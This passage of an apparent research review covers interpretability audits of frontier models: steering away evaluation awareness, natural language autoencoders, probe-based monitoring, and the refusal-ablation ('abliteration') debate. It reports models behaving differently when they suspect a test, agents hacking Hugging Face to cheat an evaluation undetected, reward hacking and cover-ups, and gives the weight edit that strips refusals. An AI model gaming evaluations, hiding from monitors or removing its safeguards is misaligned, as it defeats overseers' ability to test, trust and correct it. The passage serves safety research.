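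The researchers first looked for changes during training. They trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared its latents' activity in an early version of the model and in the final one. On the honeypot prompts, the latent whose activity increased most responds to fake or suspicious content. The researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the increase could not come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

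They also exaggerated the differences between the old and new models. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the researchers combined the scores of the two models:

amplified score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

If a word that begins a remark about testing scored 1 in Sonnet 4 and 2 in Sonnet 4.5, it would score 3 in the amplified model with *α* = 1. The amplified model's outputs mentioned tests more often and often earlier, and in one example they did so where Sonnet 4.5's output had not. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore detect signs of a test even when its output doesn't mention them.

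To test whether this awareness affected behavior, the researchers steered the model with 14 vectors. Ten were SAE latents. The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's last-token activation from the other's. They then subtracted each of the 14 vectors from the model's activations at every token while it responded to the honeypots.

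All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less. Some also made it misbehave. The highest rate was 8–9% of prompts, but most vectors produced a rate of 1–5% or zero. In the scenario with the students, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. It deleted the files when the researchers subtracted a vector representing being tested.

As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen SAE latents at the same strength as the other latents. These reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehavior was probably not just the result of disturbing the model. The control is less informative about the vectors from pairs of prompts, because the researchers scaled those separately without giving them a standard length. The 8% figure is also imprecise, since eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly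 4% to 15%. It was also the highest of 14 results, and picking the highest tends to overstate the effect.

### Whether one pair of prompts worked best

Smith and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team report that the audit revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8% and that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda makes the same point in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

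The system card does not name a best method, and the differences in vector length make a direct comparison difficult. In a second experiment, an AI auditor held longer conversations with the model, and one SAE latent and one vector from a pair of prompts each increased several kinds of concerning behavior. The audit is therefore better evidence that a single pair of sentences can be enough than that SAEs are inferior. Researchers had also first noticed the latent for fake content through the SAE.

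### How steering could mislead

A vector meant to represent testing might also represent good behavior. If so, subtracting it would make the model behave worse whether or not the model thought it was being tested, and the researchers would have caused the misbehavior they seemed to reveal. Buchan's sycophancy vector had a similar side effect of making a model agree less with true statements. Anthropic could not rule out the problem but thought it unlikely, partly because none of the paired prompts mentioned good or bad conduct. The DeepMind team also doubts that it explains the result.

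Steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning. Models that misbehave in these scenarios without steering usually reason about the action in writing first, but the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without doing so. The researchers had adjusted the steering strength by trial and error and excluded garbled responses, but a coherent response can still be less thoughtful than usual.

Evidence from unsteered behavior was weaker. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, which occasionally misbehaved. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four latents related to fake content and AI safety predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. Awareness as measured by these latents therefore explains little of the variation in misbehavior between responses.

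Choosing a vector is also harder than it was for refusal. Arditi and colleagues could choose their direction by how well removing it stopped refusals, because refusal was what they wanted to control. If auditors chose a vector by how much misbehavior it caused, they might find one that causes misbehavior directly, rather than by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. The DeepMind team recommends choosing it only by how well it suppresses that awareness. But auditors can observe only whether the model mentions a test, and several vectors suppressed these mentions without changing anything else.

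The size of the effect depended on the test. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, steering raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4 without steering. On a test involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounts for only part of the improvement over earlier models. These results do not fully support the DeepMind team's statement that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

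The steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic suggests that recognizing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without an intention to fool the testers. In an online discussion, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, one commenter argued that awareness of being tested could not be the main explanation, because in some tests the model saw only things it might also see in ordinary use. Another replied that this was weak evidence, since a scheming model would misbehave only rarely.

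### Translating activations into text

Steering requires researchers to know which concept they want to change. In many audits, they know only that a model did something odd. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to generate hypotheses in such cases. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from this description alone.

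The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to the original activation *h*. They measure success by comparing the error with what they would get by always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (mean of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out a substantial part of what the activations contained.

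Like an SAE, an NLA needs no labeled examples, but researchers can read its output directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for general readers, presents this readability as the method's advantage.

The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. In later runs, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which kept the text readable. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

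### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA descriptions referred to the language long before the model wrote in it. In one, they mentioned Russian at a point in the user's message before the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This is the most convincing of the cases because the training data confirmed a hypothesis drawn from the activations.

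In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which looked like deception. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis, which traced the influence of SAE latents on the answer, confirmed the early calculation but was less informative about the model's intentions.

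The team also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees' coding work with Claude, and both were about designing evaluations.

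With 50 chances to flag each response, small errors add up. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of ordinary responses would be flagged:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The measure also misses cases. On a blackmail test, the model itself mentioned a test in more responses than the measure flagged, and even descriptions of tokens right beside such a mention did not refer to a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

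Since nobody can observe what a model suspects, the team checked whether the measure changed when it should:

- It was generally higher on evaluations than on ordinary use.
- It rose when they steered the model toward evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away.
- It fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations that they rewrote to be more realistic.

These results are consistent with the verbalizer measuring the model's awareness of being tested, but the first and third would also occur if the verbalizer itself recognized the tests. Suppose an activation represents an engineer's affair and a plan to shut down an AI system. A language model trained on text about AI safety tests might infer that the scenario is artificial, even if the model under study had not. The researchers think a verbalizer is less able to make such inferences because it receives only one activation at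 a time, but they describe this as speculation. The steering result is better evidence because the researchers changed the activations directly.

### An auditing benchmark

The researchers also tested NLAs on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in its training rewards. An AI investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew that its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, exploited these errors. The investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, according to Anthropic. SAEs did not reliably help.

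The NLA was useful even when the investigator could not see the model's training data, which outside auditors rarely have access to. But at least 85% of the runs without that access still failed. Success also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained on a later layer revealed particular habits but not the reason behind them. The researchers had revised an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from a model's internals. This was probably fairer to the method, but it makes the results harder to compare with older ones.

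### Invented explanations

NLA descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model had just read, and further training did not make them less common. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

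Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model suspects or intends. Even if the first kind is reliable, the second may not be. With probes, the risk of fabrication is lower because most of them only compute a weighted sum. They can still respond to the wrong property, as the deception probes did on several benchmarks, but they cannot generate a plausible explanation for it.

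One way to test a description is to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and it almost always gave an even one. They edited the NLA descriptions to say that even numbers would be penalized, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the resulting vectors. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This suggests that the descriptions captured something the model was using. But small changes to the prompt altered the behavior, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

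### Monitoring models in use

Audits take place before release, but models can also misbehave in training or in use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Its main aim had been to explain neural networks completely.

Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text will miss more as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators of such incidents need to know what led the model to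 act as it did.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. One reason for caution may be the false claims in NLA descriptions. Another is the compute needed to generate the descriptions. An NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Such a monitor has to select which activations to read, and might miss the important ones.

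OpenAI gives more prominence to probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring its own internal use of models in four automated layers:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes
- **Layer 1:** a model that reviews the activity
- **Layer 2:** an agent that investigates
- **Layer 3:** a further automated investigation

People then respond to what the system finds. OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. In a layered system, a probe can be useful if it flags cases that deserve a closer look, even if it doesn't prove that a model is deceptive. Cooney and colleagues had this more modest role in mind when they described lie detectors as one tool among several.

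Probes may also help detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. Such a signal is useful even if the model does not know it is cheating. Reward hacking is also easier to label than deception, because reviewers can often see from the finished work that a model has cheated.

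### How far outsiders can check

These cases involve models that people use, and some findings had practical consequences, such as the discovery of faulty training data. But developers have published few such cases and choose which ones to publish. They also control most of the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August 2026 report for the evaluation organization METR. The reviewers worked only from the report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not repeat its measurements. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

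Greater access would not solve the problem of labels, because nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in a situation it believed to be real. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes testing the steering method on models trained to act differently when they are being evaluated, so that the correct answer is known. The method has worked if steering makes such a model behave during a test as it does elsewhere. But evaluation awareness that is deliberately trained into a model may be easier to suppress than awareness that develops during ordinary training.

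The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### Comparison with the methods used on refusal

Several of these techniques closely resemble those that researchers have used on refusal.

| Technique | Use on refusal | Use on frontier models | Main difference |
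|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between activations | Averages over many harmful and harmless prompts | One pair of prompts about testing or fiction | Researchers can't directly observe whether awareness is gone |
| Probes | Predict whether a model will refuse | Flag possible misbehavior by agents | An alarm usually needs further investigation |
| SAE latents | Separate harm from refusal | Find what changed during training | Researchers don't know in advance what to look for |
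| NLAs | – | Suggest explanations for odd behavior | Output is text, which may be false |

The resemblance doesn't show that refusal research led developers to adopt these techniques. Panickssery and colleagues used contrasting examples to steer corrigibility and other behaviors in 2023, before Arditi and colleagues published their refusal direction.

The methods of refusal research have carried over to these audits better than its main finding, that removing one direction is usually enough to stop a model from refusing. In Sonnet 4.5, many vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but only some of them changed its behavior, and only on some tests. Anthropic suspects that both evaluation awareness and the tendency to behave well have complex representations with many dimensions.

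## The dispute over whether refusal is the right thing to study

Neel Nanda, who supervised the 2024 refusal project, described it as interpretability research first and foremost, and not directly safety research, in the comments on the preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The team had wanted to test its ideas about the inside of a model by seeing whether they could do anything useful on a real task. He thought the project had tentatively succeeded, "though less than I would have liked". He also wrote that he cared a lot about deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that its developers would not approve of, but that refusal was not very relevant to it.

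A reader objected to treating refusal as a safety topic, arguing that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned and that refusals mostly enforce a company's policies against its own users. Nanda agreed that some refusals are silly. But he expected that models would eventually be able to help terrorists make better biological weapons, and that companies would want to sell access to such models. He wanted those models to be as hard to jailbreak as possible.

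Most of the argument that followed was about whether the result validated anything.

### The missing baseline

One critic did not see how the technique improved on existing methods. Researchers already knew that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples removes a model's refusals, and the critic suspected that anyone without a favorite technique would choose fine-tuning. If so, the experiment had achieved nothing that required looking inside the model, and it did not lower the chance that "your techniques are fake and your models of interpretability are wrong".

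Nanda conceded that ablation was not a qualitative improvement on fine-tuning, but he still counted a cheaper way of stripping the safeguards from a model's weights as a real result, "albeit the opposite of useful". Ablation can jailbreak a 70-billion-parameter model in minutes and needs less memory than fine-tuning. Defenders of the work also pointed to Simon Lermen, who had helped develop one of the earlier fine-tuning methods. When Lermen needed a jailbroken Llama 3 70B for other research, he chose ablation, though he had help from Arditi.

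Comparing ablation with fine-tuning would settle whether ablation is the best way to remove refusals, but not whether a single direction controls them, because fine-tuning can remove refusals either way. The less likely ablation was to work if the single-direction claim were false, the more its success supports that claim. Ablating a random direction has little effect on refusal, so the result does support it. But the critic doubted interpretability methods in general, and one success with one behavior is weak evidence about those.

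### Choosing the topic first

Lawrence Chan, another interpretability researcher, joined the thread to defend refusal as a topic. He thinks one of the field's biggest problems is that researchers misread their evidence and believe they have discovered something profound. His example was grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. He and others had published an explanation that later proved incomplete in important ways. Among other things, it neglected how the size of a network's weights affects how fast the network learns.

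Researchers can guard against such mistakes by being extremely rigorous at every step, which Chan considers very hard in deep learning, or by trying to do something new and difficult on a real system. Chan defended refusal as a subject for the second approach because it is a hard topic that many people care about. He did not think it mattered more for catastrophic risk than, say, why models hallucinate, or that the refusal results were better grounded than other research on steering and probes.

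Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, connected this defense to the streetlight effect. Someone who searches a model for anything interpretable may find a feature for Arabic text, he said, whereas the refusal team had picked one of a fairly small number of practically important behaviors and achieved something interesting with it. Shah agreed that the team had not yet beaten well-tuned baselines, but he thought the result should count against the idea that interpretability only seems to work because of an extreme streetlight effect. The critic accepted that this made the results slightly better.

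A rough calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose a method works on either 90% of concepts or only 5%, and we want to know which. A researcher who tries 100 concepts and reports the best one will almost certainly have a success to report in either case, because even the poor method works at least once with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

A researcher who names one concept in advance succeeds with probability 0.9 if the method is good and 0.05 if it is poor. A success is therefore evidence that the method is good, with a likelihood ratio of 18 to 1.

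Shah's argument assumes that the named concept is no easier than the others. Suppose the poor method works on 60% of behaviors as clear-cut as refusal, while the good one still works on 90%. A success then favors the good method by only 1.5 to 1. The argument therefore answers the complaint that researchers browse until something works, but not the complaint that they choose refusal because the prompts and labels are easy to get.

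The team also changed its goal from finding a circuit to controlling refusal. In a retrospective on the post, Nanda describes jailbreaking models with a single direction as a fallback that Arditi developed from partial results. The team was still studying refusal, but it had more than one chance to find something interesting about it.

### How the technique spread

According to the retrospective, the paper's influence surprised Nanda. He had thought it was already widely accepted that most concepts correspond to single directions, so he did not consider the paper a big deal. It became his most cited paper from MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, with more than 400 citations. He says it inspired at least some research inside every frontier lab.

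Many users simply wanted open models that don't refuse. Ablation as Arditi and colleagues first described it changes activations while the model runs, but the preview post also gave a way to make the change permanent. Each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream becomes

*W*′ = *W* − *uu*ᵀ*W*

where *u* is the refusal direction scaled to length one. The edit removes from every column of *W* its component along *u*, so the model can no longer write anything in that direction. It has the same effect as ablating the direction at every layer and token, and anyone can share the edited weights as an ordinary model.

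Users adapted the technique under the name "abliteration", apparently with some further training to repair side effects. Nanda reports that about 5,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Three of them have more than 100,000 downloads each.

This uptake is good evidence that the effect is real, since people with no stake in the theory have found that it works. It also partly answers the critic who asked about baselines. One of the post's authors admitted not knowing why people prefer abliteration to fine-tuning, but took the preference to mean that abliteration is better by some measure. Nanda guesses that it is cheaper and easier, and that other people wrote good libraries and tutorials for it.

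The popularity of abliterated models is weak evidence about what the direction represents, because people who download them want compliance and would be just as satisfied whatever the removed direction represented. Citation counts also do not measure how much interpretability research concerns refusal, because researchers may cite the paper for its method or as a familiar example.

Popularity also does not show that an idea is new. Nanda often meets people who wrongly believe that the paper introduced steering vectors. When the preview appeared, Andy Zou, the lead author of *Representation Engineering*, objected that the post did not cite his team's work, which he said had already shown that adding a direction could jailbreak a model. In *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Arditi first responded to the suggestion that the post duplicated Zou's work, then said that the request for a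 citation was reasonable and that his own team was at fault for the omission. His team added a section on earlier research.

Popularity can make the streetlight problem worse, because every new library and tutorial makes refusal easier to study, whether or not researchers learn more about anything else from it. In 2024, Chan listed other drawbacks of fashionable topics: they become crowded, earlier work can mislead newcomers, and people may begin to treat AI safety as only a matter of training models to be harmless.

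Nanda also reconsidered the decision to publish. The team had argued that anyone who wanted a jailbroken open model could already make one cheaply by fine-tuning. He now says he underestimated the demand for an easier method. He still thinks such models would have been available anyway, and that the paper's effect on research matters more.

### The test for a good proxy

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a more general account of what a convenient task is good for. They advise researchers to choose a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as detecting deception in future systems. Because researchers can't study future systems directly, they also need a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and that gives clear feedback.

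A proxy task is good if success on it would really make researchers more confident that they had made progress toward the goal. In terms of probability,

new odds of progress = old odds × *P*(success | progress) / *P*(success | no progress)

If a method is equally likely to succeed on the task with or without progress toward the goal, the ratio is 1. Success is then no evidence of progress, and researchers should choose another task.

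A proxy task can be as simple as a prediction that could prove false, and the team uses refusal as an example. If a single direction controls refusal, ablating it should jailbreak the model, and it did. The team asks that new methods be compared with simpler ones and that claims of understanding yield nontrivial predictions. This distinction explains part of the 2024 disagreement. The critic judged ablation as a method for removing refusals, but ablation also tested a claim about how models refuse.

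Some of that claim's predictions were harder to satisfy than others. The researchers chose the direction partly for how well removing it stopped refusals, so removing it was fairly likely to stop refusals on new requests too. For the preview post, they chose the direction without considering how well adding it caused refusals, so addition was a more independent test, although they described the result as unsurprising given earlier work.

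The DeepMind team believes that interpretability research on today's models contributes to safety mostly through its methods, because most facts about these models will not be directly useful for future ones. On this view, it would not matter much if deception had no single direction, as long as researchers could still study it by contrasting examples and testing the result by intervention.

Once people optimize a proxy task, it tends to stop tracking what they wanted it to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team imagines a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely. The team recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own proxies, for instance by testing on different data and asking what the measure would overlook. This advice is sensible but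 hardest to follow when nobody can yet observe the real goal.

A reader of the post offered a defense of easy tasks that does not require them to be good proxies. You should look for your keys under the lamp first, the reader wrote, because you will find them faster if they are there. The arithmetic can support this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the lamp, which takes one minute to search, and an 80% chance that they are in the park, which takes an hour. If each search has to be completed, the expected times are:

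- **Lamp first:** 1 + 0.8 × 60 = 49 minutes
- **Park first:** 60 + 0.2 × 1 = 60.2 minutes

Refusal is the better place to start because it is easier to study, even though safety researchers will probably have to study other behaviors to find what they are looking for. But they need to be able to recognize when refusal can't provide it, and then move on. Research on refusal has no natural stopping point, because there is always more to learn about refusal itself.

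### Metrics and understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) argues that the DeepMind approach puts interpretability in an impossible position. One can judge research by whether it reveals how a model works or by whether it improves a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. Yogesh fears that the second standard will displace the first. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and researchers who do it must compete with people who only write prompts or collect better training data. On this argument, the projects that survive will be the ones that beat those simpler methods, whether or not they show how models work.

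Yogesh's example is Anthropic's NLAs. Users can't trace an NLA's description of an activation to a particular part of that activation, so the description explains little about the mechanism. The descriptions can also be false, so NLAs may be unreliable as safety tools too. Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit to judging their work either by how well it explains mechanisms or by how useful it is for safety.

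The history of refusal research gives this worry some support. Users of abliterated models don't need to know how a model arrives at a refusal, which the original team left largely unexplained. But other researchers later asked what the refusal direction represents, and some of their answers had practical uses. Zhao and colleagues built a detector of harmful requests after separating harmfulness from refusal. Coalson and Hong used the finding that several directions can control refusal to train models to resist jailbreaks. In these cases, better understanding helped improve a metric, so the two goals do not always compete.

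The DeepMind team points out that a proxy task can also measure understanding. When investigators must find a goal that someone else planted in a model, their score depends on whether they work out something true about the model. This answers Yogesh only in part, because the investigators may find the goal by asking good questions and learn nothing about the mechanism.

### Research without a stated payoff

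Another objection is that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Richard, a commenter on the DeepMind team's post, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before coming up with them. He suspects that reasoning about impact steers people away from open-ended curiosity. He later said he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognize before they had to rely on it.

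Shah replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that many people believe such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Richard thinks much of it could do harm as easily as good, while Shah expects it to help on balance.

The DeepMind team accepts that aiming for quick results might sacrifice some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. They want some to continue but think researchers are already drawn to it more than its value justifies. They recommend checking after about two weeks whether an exploration has led to anything testable. They note that people outside the AI companies, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, have argued for a broadly similar approach.

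The refusal project partly supports both sides. Nobody set out to produce a popular jailbreak, which supports Richard's point that researchers often can't foresee how their work will be useful. But the project succeeded only after the team tried to use its partial results. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic combines the two approaches. Its members follow their curiosity about a model's behavior for as long as it seems productive and use an objective task mainly to check what they find.

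### Refusal as a proxy for preventing misuse

Refusal is close to the behavior developers want when they try to prevent misuse. A developer who wants to stop a future model from helping with a biological weapon wants it to refuse, among other safeguards. If researchers made a current model reliably refuse harmful requests under every known kind of attack while still answering harmless questions, they would have good reason to think they had made progress.

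The famous result does not pass this test so easily, because it succeeded at removing refusals. It showed that the safeguards of open models are fragile, which developers need to know, but a better way to break a safeguard does not make misuse harder. Defenses such as Coalson and Hong's are more direct evidence of progress, though they mainly help when users cannot access the weights, the situation Nanda had in mind in 2024.

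Refusal can differ from the goal, as in models that refuse nearly everything and agents that do harm through their tools. Benchmarks also consist mostly of short, openly harmful requests, but someone planning a serious attack might split the work into innocent-looking questions.

People also disagree about how much this goal matters. Chan found it hard to imagine users' jailbreaks leading to an existential catastrophe before some more direct danger did, such as people fine-tuning models to be dangerous. Another commenter thought developers should not train models capable of helping with biological weapons, or should destroy them, instead of relying on refusals that someone might get around. Even if these doubts about the goal are justified, refusal could still be a good proxy for it.

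### Refusal as a proxy for detecting deception

Refusal is a much worse proxy for deception. Deception is hard to study mainly because researchers lack reliable examples and because a deceptive model may have a reason to hide what it is doing. Refusal presents neither obstacle, so a method can succeed on refusal without any progress on them. Success does show that a new method can find and control a behavior when good labels are available, which is useful to know.

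A method that fails on refusal may still work on other behaviors. Panickssery and colleagues' steering method worked much better on corrigibility than on refusal, so anyone who had used refusal to screen methods in 2023 would have discarded it.

If researchers judged all their tools by performance on refusal, they would also tend to keep the ones that need labeled examples and drop the ones that don't, such as SAEs. Refusal is a very clear target, whereas the DeepMind team values SAEs mainly for discovering things nobody expected. Choosing refusal because it is easy to study could therefore leave researchers with the wrong tools as well as the wrong findings.

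Researchers could make refusal a better proxy by removing some of its advantages. The DeepMind team suggests adding artificial restrictions to a task. For example, researchers might let only a weaker model read a current model's outputs, to imitate the problem of studying an AI whose work people can't judge. They could similarly give investigators a chat model and unsorted prompts and ask which behaviors training had added, without telling them that the subject was refusal. The investigators' answers could then be checked against what is already known about refusal. This would test whether a tool can reveal a behavior without labels, but not whether it can reveal one that a model is hiding.

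Refusal can also stand in for secrecy. A model that won't explain how to make a weapon may still contain that information, and the team proposes testing methods for uncovering secrets by trying to extract such knowledge from models with good refusal training. Researchers can check whether the extracted information is correct. This task is closer to an audit for hidden knowledge than ordinary refusal experiments are, but the refusal shows that the model is withholding something, so the investigators know what information to look for.

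The team's preferred proxies for deception also have weaknesses. For hidden goals, the team recommends audits like the one Marks and colleagues organized. But some investigators in that audit had a dataset that included a few obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. For lies, the team suggests studying false reports in realistic situations, such as when coding agents fake their tests, but concedes that researchers could reasonably wait for clearer cases of deception.

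One commenter argued that planted flaws will often be more informative than natural behavior, because future models will know more about their situation and may be scheming. For example, a future model might notice when investigators write the start of its answer to draw out a secret. Researchers could test this now by training a model to expect the trick. Someone replying from the DeepMind side accepted planted flaws for narrow tests like this one, but was more skeptical of exploring such models freely, since the findings may be a quirk of the method used to plant the flaw. Refusal avoids that problem because it comes from ordinary training, but that training also teaches models to refuse openly.
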